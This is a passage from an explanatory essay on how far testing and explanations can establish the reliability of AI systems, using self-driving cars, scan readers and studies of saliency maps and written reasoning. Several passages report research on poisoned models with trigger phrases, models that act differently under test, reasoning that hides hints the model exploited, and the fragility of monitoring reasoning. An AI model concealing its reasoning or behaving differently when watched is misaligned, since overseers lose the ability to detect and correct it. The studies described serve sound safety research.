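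This evidence partly counters Kalra and Paddock's pessimism, because researchers can detect a very large reduction in serious injuries long before they can estimate deaths precisely. But Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers, so the strongest evidence arrived after the cars were on the road. The cars can also contact a remote human agent for information in difficult situations, so their record reflects any help they received.

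Measured reliability also depends on which failures are counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, counted crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. In San Francisco the reduction was 35%, while Waymo's own figure for crashes with any reported injury there was 90%. The two studies cover different periods and count different things, so both figures could be right. A city concerned mainly with injuries might reasonably use a different measure from one concerned with blocked streets.

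### When the test does not match the use

The rule of three assumes that test cases come from the same mix as the cases in use. Suppose the scan reader gets 2% of sharp images wrong and 22% of blurred ones. If 5% of the supplier's test images were blurred, the supplier would have measured 30 errors per 1,000 scans. The same system would make 50 errors per 1,000 scans in a busy emergency department where 15% of images are blurred. A larger test with the supplier's mix would have given a more precise estimate of the error rate for that mix, but it would not have revealed the department's higher rate.

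Waymo's researchers try to avoid this mistake by comparing the cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. They cannot make that comparison for conditions in which the cars have hardly driven. The cities in Waymo's data get no significant snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways because the cars had driven too few miles on them. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Even within those limits, IIHS found that crash rates varied widely between cities, from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was fairly small. The overall average would be a poor guide for a city unlike any of these.

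Errors can also occur together. Suppose the hospital group tests the system on 1,000 scans from each of 30 scanners and finds no errors. If the group is worried about a scanner setting that spoils every image from a machine, these 30,000 scans count as only 30 trials, one per scanner. By the rule of three, the test then shows only that fewer than about 1 scanner in 10 has the setting. A hospital that installs the system on a new scanner could still get hundreds of wrong readings in a day.

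Suppliers also change their systems after testing them. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". An update breaks that assumption, and retraining can change a model's outputs in ways nobody intended. A new version usually shares most of its behaviour with the old one, so restarting the count of clean trials after every update, as the assumption strictly requires, is excessive when the change is small. But nobody can tell from the count alone how much of the old evidence still applies.

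Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. To approve a new version, the company sets acceptance criteria in advance and makes a structured argument, called a safety case, that the version meets them. It later uses the crash record to check whether this process works. This approach is sensible, but it means that the impressive crash figures describe the average of past versions, not the version now on the road.

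The cases that matter most may be too rare for a general test to measure. If a dangerous type of bleed appears once in 2,000 scans, a test of 30,000 scans will include about 15 examples. Even if the system catches all 15, it could still be missing almost one in five such bleeds. Testers can collect more examples of a rare case they know about, but not of one they haven't thought of, such as the trigger phrase in a poisoned language model. Some recent models also show signs of distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence than it seems.

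### Right on average and right every time

A high average score can hide a small group of cases on which a system nearly always fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving language models questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Others ask the model to sort a list or follow a simple rule about letters.

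The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change details such as names, word order or layout but keep the task equally hard. At least three of four people had to answer each original correctly without tools. Kelly and colleagues then asked each of 18 models every question six times.

On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

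Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model had the same 97% chance on every try at every question, it would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The five best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions, and they got most of the others right every time. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got right on only some tries.

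These two kinds of failure call for different precautions. A user can often discover the inconsistent kind by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Repetition doesn't help with a question the model always gets wrong, and may make the user more confident in the wrong answer. In the hospital, 50 errors in 1,000 scans would be the same error rate whether they were spread at random or all fell on patients with metal implants, but in the second case every patient with an implant might get a wrong reading.

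Models often fail on the same question, so a second model is a weaker check than its own accuracy suggests. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. People and models tended to find different categories hard. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, while the people did best on the visual questions. A human reviewer therefore has a chance to notice what a model misses, though these results don't show whether reviewers do so in practice.

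Kelly and colleagues' scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because the exam deliberately uses unrepresentative questions, each of which had caused at least one model to fail while the exam was being written. The people who tried the final original questions were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked these people to answer 16 times in a row, so the exam does not show that people are more consistent than models. It does show that a model can fail on an easy question after succeeding on three almost identical ones, so it is risky to infer from a few good answers that the model has mastered a task.

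### What regulators accept as evidence

Aviation authorities faced the limits of testing long before machine learning. They expect a catastrophic failure in a large passenger aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. They therefore also accept evidence about how developers built the flight software. Developers must show, for example, which code implements each requirement and which tests cover it.

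This approach doesn't transfer easily to a neural network, which has no particular lines of code for recognising a runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed a substitute, called learning assurance, in guidance published in 2024. An applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent those conditions, and estimates how well the model will perform on new data. The guidance covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them, and whose models keep fixed parameters in service. The agency also expects applicants to collect data and keep assessing safety while the system is in operation.

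The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use. The agency plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. Both agencies are in effect trying to keep the system and its conditions stable enough for the test evidence to remain relevant.

Medical devices change more often, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek authorisation for updates in advance. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan with its device that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. In draft guidance a month later, the FDA recommended testing on data kept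 separate from the training data, reporting results for relevant groups of patients, and planning how to monitor performance after release.

Monitoring can take weeks to reveal a problem. Suppose the scan reader's error rate suddenly rises from 5% to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the hospital needs to check about 820 scans against a reliable answer. If radiologists check 50 a day, this takes over two weeks, and by then the system has misread about 330 more scans than it would have at the 5% rate. Checking more scans each day shortens the delay but takes more of the radiologists' time.

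Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach for cars, with pilot studies before widespread use and rules designed from the start to change as evidence accumulates. These measures let people use a system before they have complete proof of its reliability, while limiting how many people a mistake can affect.

### Outputs that can be checked directly

For some tasks, nobody needs to know how reliable the system is, because users can check each output without trusting the system. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten could still be useful, because users can easily identify and discard the wrong answers.

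Mathematical proof is the most developed example. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both a theorem and its proof in a form a computer can follow. A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts the proof only if all of them follow from the rules of logic and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a long proof from an unreliable model, that proof is as good as one from a famous mathematician. Kelly and colleagues mention a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, among recent advances in AI. The hypothesis concerns functions that describe how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than a century.

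Lean's kernel checks the steps of a proof, so a reviewer doesn't have to, but someone still has to read the statement being proved. For example, a hospital might want proof that its booking software never gives two patients the same scanner at once. A programmer might formalise this as "no two bookings on a scanner have the same start time". The software could satisfy that condition and still book one patient from 9:00 to 9:30 and another from 9:15 to 9:45. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though both patients would be booked on the same scanner from 9:15 to 9:30.

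Some mistakes of this kind are harder to spot. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, the theorem is true but never applies to anything. Anyone relying on a proof therefore has to check the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. This is usually far less work than following the whole proof, though the statement for a large piece of software may run to many pages.

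Most decisions about people have no such check. Nobody can write down a formal condition that a scan meets if and only if the patient is bleeding, so the hospital has to rely on expert readings, further scans or what happens to the patient later. The lender has even less evidence. It eventually learns which approved applicants failed to repay, but it cannot tell how many good borrowers it turned away unless it lends to some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

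## What explanations reveal about how an output was reached

When nobody can check an output directly, people often ask how the system reached it. A radiologist may trust a warning more after learning that the system responded to a bright crescent inside the skull. The fourth premise of the argument from reliability is that such explanations do not resolve the uncertainty that remains after testing. How far this is true depends on the kind of explanation and whether it is correct.

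### Five ways to explain one scan

Suppose the hospital's system gives a scan a 0.8 probability of bleeding. The most familiar explanation is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most to the output. Some methods calculate how much the probability would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Others hide part of the image and record the change in probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when the software covers the left edge of the brain, that region gets a strong colour. For a loan application, the explanation would highlight facts such as income instead of pixels.

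An explanation can also point to similar training cases. The radiologist would see a few old scans, with their labels, that the model represents in nearly the same way as the new one. Some models are designed to work this way, comparing each new image with a stored set of typical examples called prototypes.

A model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation. It might add points for the size, density and position of a bright area, and the radiologist could redo the sum. But another program has to measure the bright area first, and that program may be a neural network that nobody can read.

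Language models that accept images can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For this scan, the text might mention the crescent and the patient's recent fall.

The newest approach translates a model's internal activity into text. Between input and output, a network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A second model is trained to convert these numbers into a description such as "head injury, bright area on the left".

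An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the output, but it can convince a reader just by fitting what they already believe. Suppose the hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the model has learned to respond to that scanner's label in the corner of the image. A map that coloured the crescent the radiologist expects to see would be convincing but wrong, while the correct map would colour the label and look absurd to the radiologist.

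Even a faithful explanation covers only one output. It could show that the model responded to the crescent in this scan, but not how many crescents the model misses in others. To learn that, the hospital would still need its 300 scans with known bleeds.

### Heat maps of a broken model

If a saliency map shows what a model has learned, destroying what the model has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular saliency methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its parameters with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals.

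The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as the network lost its training, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, even when every layer was random. Someone using either of the last two methods to look for faults in a model would have seen much the same picture of a bird from a trained network as from an untrained one.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. A map that neatly outlines the right object is therefore weak evidence that the model used that object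 to reach its output.

The results of *Sanity Checks* are not conclusive, because they depend partly on the images used. When an image contains one object on a plain background, a method may outline that object whichever network it is applied to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests. It highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random network.

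The hospital therefore learns most from a map when the scan contains both a plausible cause, such as a crescent, and a distraction, such as a scanner label. If the crescent is the only unusual thing in the image, a map that colours it reveals little about the model.

### When explanations disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation methods on the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 of them, 21 of whom had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two methods explain the same loan refusal differently, with one counting a bankruptcy towards refusal and the other counting it towards approval.

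Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure was the share of top features that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k

One study compared explanation methods on criminal records with seven features, scoring each pair of methods by the share of their top five features that they had in common. Two lists of five chosen from seven must share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average about 0.71. A fairly high score is therefore weak evidence that two methods agree. The order of the features is more revealing, since 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked them in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

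The explanation methods disagreed more about news articles, where each word is a feature. When Krishna and colleagues counted only words that two methods ranked in the same position among their top 11, agreement was mostly below 10%. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both alter parts of the input, shared 95% of their top regions, but two gradient-based methods had almost no correlation when compared pixel by pixel.

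Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose the lender adopts a new score equal to 2 × income + savings, both in thousands, and an applicant earns 20 and has saved 60. An extra thousand of income would add 2 to the score, while an extra thousand of savings would add 1, so a gradient method ranks income first. But income contributed 40 points to the applicant's score and savings contributed 60, so a method that multiplies each gradient by its input ranks savings first. Both explanations are faithful, but an applicant who wants to know what to change needs the first, while a manager who wants to know what makes up the score needs the second.

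Few users seem to choose between methods on these grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people who work on machine learning and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would make explanations somewhat less confusing for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model.

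### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning often looks like a complete account of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switched to C, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

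When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that reasoning accurately reports how the model reached its answer. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

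Both models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

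The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency, compared with 53.9% of those that appealed to someone's opinion. A hospital that planned to rely on a model's written reasoning would therefore need to know the rate for its own model and for the influences it worries about, such as a referring doctor's guess in the patient's notes.

These percentages depend on how acknowledgement is judged. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn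 about the hint.

Similar problems arise without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a sensible-looking argument each time. The arguments cannot both be sound, and something else may have produced the answers. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves less than other models, but still did so.

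Written reasoning is still useful, because even an incomplete account can reveal that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking it for signs of such intent, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. The paper also warns that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, and evidence from more recent models supports the warning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

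### Translating internal activity

If more of a model's work happens without appearing in the text it writes, researchers have to look inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used on its own language models. The method trains two more copies of the model. One turns an activation, a set of numbers from inside the model, into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about them. After training, the pair preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

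The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions written in English. The translated activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before any obvious cue appeared in the question. This suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

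Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the translations describe something that affects the output. When Claude was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the translation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the translation and edited related words to match. They then turned the original and edited translations back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with a rhyme from the edited version. The translation therefore described part of what determined the rhyme, though evidently not all of it.

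The translations also contain many false statements. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the input. General themes were right more often than details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Researchers can check a statement about the input by reading the input, but they can't check a statement about what the model was planning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the translations to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

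Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of how much the translator helps. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden motive, and automated auditors tried to identify it without seeing the training data. The auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translator and less than 3% without it. That is a large improvement, but even with the translator they failed in at least 85% of attempts, so finding nothing would have been a poor reason to declare the model safe.

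Developers have adjusted their aims accordingly. Anthropic's interpretability team long sought to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on safety work likely to produce results within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of the monitors Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

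### Does reliability require an explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should not insist on knowing how an AI system reaches its outputs, because they do not insist on knowing how a drug works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. They rely on trials that show whether a treatment works. London concluded that a hospital could harm its patients by choosing a less accurate system because it was easier to explain.

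Medical history also supports his view, because explanations have sometimes misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the chest muscles as well as the breast, guided by a theory of how the disease spread. Trials eventually showed that women who had less drastic surgery lived just as long.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reached a very different conclusion the same year, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She shares London's distrust of explanations added afterwards. If a simple explanation matched a complex model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users do not know which cases those are. She recommends building models that people can read from the start.

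Rudin denied that using an interpretable model usually reduces accuracy, at least for records made up of meaningful facts. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on a long questionnaire. If Rudin is right, such cases do not require London's choice between accuracy and explanation.

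Reading a model can reveal dangers that testing misses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home could have put these patients in serious danger. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, but a doctor who read the model could see that something was wrong.

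London's side can reasonably reply that the model predicted deaths under the care patients were already receiving, and that the records could not show whether it was safe to send anyone home. A trial of sending patients home would have tested that. But it could also have exposed them to the danger it was meant to detect, so it would have been useful to read the model first.

Rudin's side can also question the comparison with drugs. A drug is the same substance in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly, but a model may receive images from a new scanner or a form with a mistyped number. Rudin noted that errors in COMPAS's input data can affect decisions about a person's freedom, and they are hard to notice when nobody can see how the tool calculates its score.

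Readable models also have limits. A short list of rules shows which facts the model associates with an outcome, but London warned that users may mistake these associations for causes. It is harder to build readable models for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin cites networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, but seeing the prototype doesn't fully explain why the model matched it. The radiologist could see that the new scan resembles an old one without knowing whether the model matched the crescents or the scanner labels.

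London is right that a system can be shown to be reliable without an explanation. If it handles 30,000 representative cases without an error, that is evidence of reliability whether or not anyone understands how it works. Rudin's advice is strongest where a readable model performs as well as a complex one, since the hospital or court then gives up nothing by choosing it. The dispute continues over the many systems, including most systems that interpret scans, that are not readable and have not been tested under every condition that matters.

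### The COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported AI systems that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks the same way to find out what these systems relied on. Their 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use the source of an image as a shortcut, as with Zech's pneumonia detectors.

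The networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models did no better. Counting only the Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 did not improve the results either, so harder cases alone do not explain the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues then drew saliency maps to look for the cause. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The letters differed in style between the two sources. A separate network, trained to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 cases and vice versa, changed the lungs but often added or removed these letters too.

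A map can highlight something that had little effect on the output, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of disease rose about a millionfold for the patient without COVID-19 and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the patient with it. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none had as large an effect on the COVID-19 image, and only four did on the other. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the odds about 700-fold. These tests used individual images, so they show that the features could change a prediction, but not how often they did.

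This is perhaps the best case for explanations, but it also supports London in one respect, because the test at other hospitals came first and revealed the failure without any explanation. The maps then suggested why the networks had failed, and the swaps confirmed it.

Explanations also helped here because testing at new hospitals can miss a shortcut that works there too. The difference in how patients were positioned appeared in both the original and the Spanish data, so a network that relied on it would have scored well in Spain for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, and that developers should have to use explanation methods before a system reaches patients.

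That requirement would help only if developers followed each explanation with a test. The maps suggested that the networks were using the letters, and changing the letters confirmed it. The hospital with the portable scanner could run a similar test by erasing the scanner's label from some scans and checking whether the predicted probability of bleeding changes. This takes minutes, but someone first has to suspect that the label affects the prediction.

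The problem extended beyond the systems that DeGrave and colleagues copied. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of imaging models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcuts as a major reason. Developers can look for some shortcuts in the data before training a system. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, a diagnostic model could learn to rely on the same property.

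These detectors found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in one widely used public dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was the Valencia collection from which DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish COVID-19 cases. They combined those cases with healthy X-rays from another Valencia hospital, and networks trained on the result still failed on images from elsewhere. Even if a dataset passes a check for sharpness and contrast, the data can still contain a shortcut that nobody thought to look for once it is combined with another dataset.

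## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

The researchers who investigated the COVID-19 networks could follow up a suspicious heat map with a test, but a radiologist with a long queue has a few minutes to accept or reject each output. When time is this short, an explanation helps if reviewers who see it accept more correct outputs and reject more wrong ones than reviewers who see only the output.

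Overall accuracy can rise even if reviewers get worse at rejecting wrong outputs. Suppose a radiologist reviews an AI's readings of 1,000 scans and accepts 80% of the 950 correct readings and 60% of the 50 wrong ones. If accepting a correct reading or rejecting a wrong one counts as a success, she succeeds on 760 + 20 = 780 scans. Heat maps explaining the readings then make her more likely to accept both correct and wrong ones, so the rates rise to 90% and 70%. She now succeeds on 855 + 15 = 870 scans, but she catches 15 errors instead of 20.

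In general, if explanations raise both acceptance rates by d and the system is right in a share q of cases, accuracy changes by

q × d − (1 − q) × d = (2q − 1) × d

This is positive for any system that is right more than half the time. The hospital might conclude that the heat maps improved checking, but it would have had 950 correct readings with no reviewer.

People's opinions of an explanation are an even poorer guide. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of them wrong. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each answer was justified. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for correct answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones.

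### Experiments with highlighted words and images

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People would have improved as much just by agreeing with the AI more often.

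Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

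On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Adding highlighted words gave 88%, which is no real difference. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors without help, which may have taught them to be wary of the AI.

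Clinicians have more knowledge and more at stake than online workers, but they had similar trouble in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and their colleagues. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case notes and chest X-rays, first unaided and then with an AI model. For three of the patients, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

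Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The smaller loss with explanations could be due to chance, since the margin of error for their effect runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

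Highlighting added just as little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and the further rise to 88.5% with a saliency map was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study among the more reliable in its field. The accuracy of the AI's advice seems to matter more than having an explanation for it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that incorrect advice made clinicians perform worse in nine of the ten studies that examined it.

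### Why a route through a maze is easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people ignore explanations when checking one is as much work as doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they tested this using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

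Across five studies with 731 participants, the drawn route helped only when the maze was hard. People who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but it made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, because following it took too much effort. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also caught more errors when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

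These results suggest that people don't defer to machines blindly, and that designers and employers can influence how carefully people check the outputs. But the experiment's explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas a real system can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper lists 29 earlier tests of explanations. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves,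 with the results already available to them.

Finding the way out of a 50 × 50 maze can mean exploring many dead ends, but if an AI explains its choice of exit by drawing a route, the reader only has to follow the line. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, even if the explanation isn't faithful to how the AI found it. If the line crosses a wall, the reader knows that this route fails, but the exit could still be right because another route might lead there.

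If people can recognise every correct answer, even a very poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 10% of the time. The person accepts the AI's answer after verifying that it is correct and otherwise solves the problem alone, so the pair is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

When a saliency map highlights a bright crescent on a head scan, the radiologist still has to decide whether the crescent is blood. The highlighting may save her some searching, and may draw her attention to a bleed she would have missed. But when the system misses a bleed, the map is unlikely to highlight it, so the map is least useful for the error that matters most.

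If the map highlights the scanner's label instead, the radiologist learns that the system had a bad reason for its output. But the patient may still be bleeding, so the radiologist has to read the scan from the beginning. Fok and Weld warn that a reviewer in this position may reject a correct answer because the explanation was wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain any answer in fluent prose, but fluency doesn't necessarily make an explanation easier to verify. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about conservation research, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation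 of the answer.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% |
| Written explanation | 25 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% |

The last two columns follow from the overall accuracy, the 30% share of wrong answers, and the overall acceptance rates (71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%) that Irons and colleagues report. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who read an explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as those who read the paragraphs. They were just as confident in their judgements.

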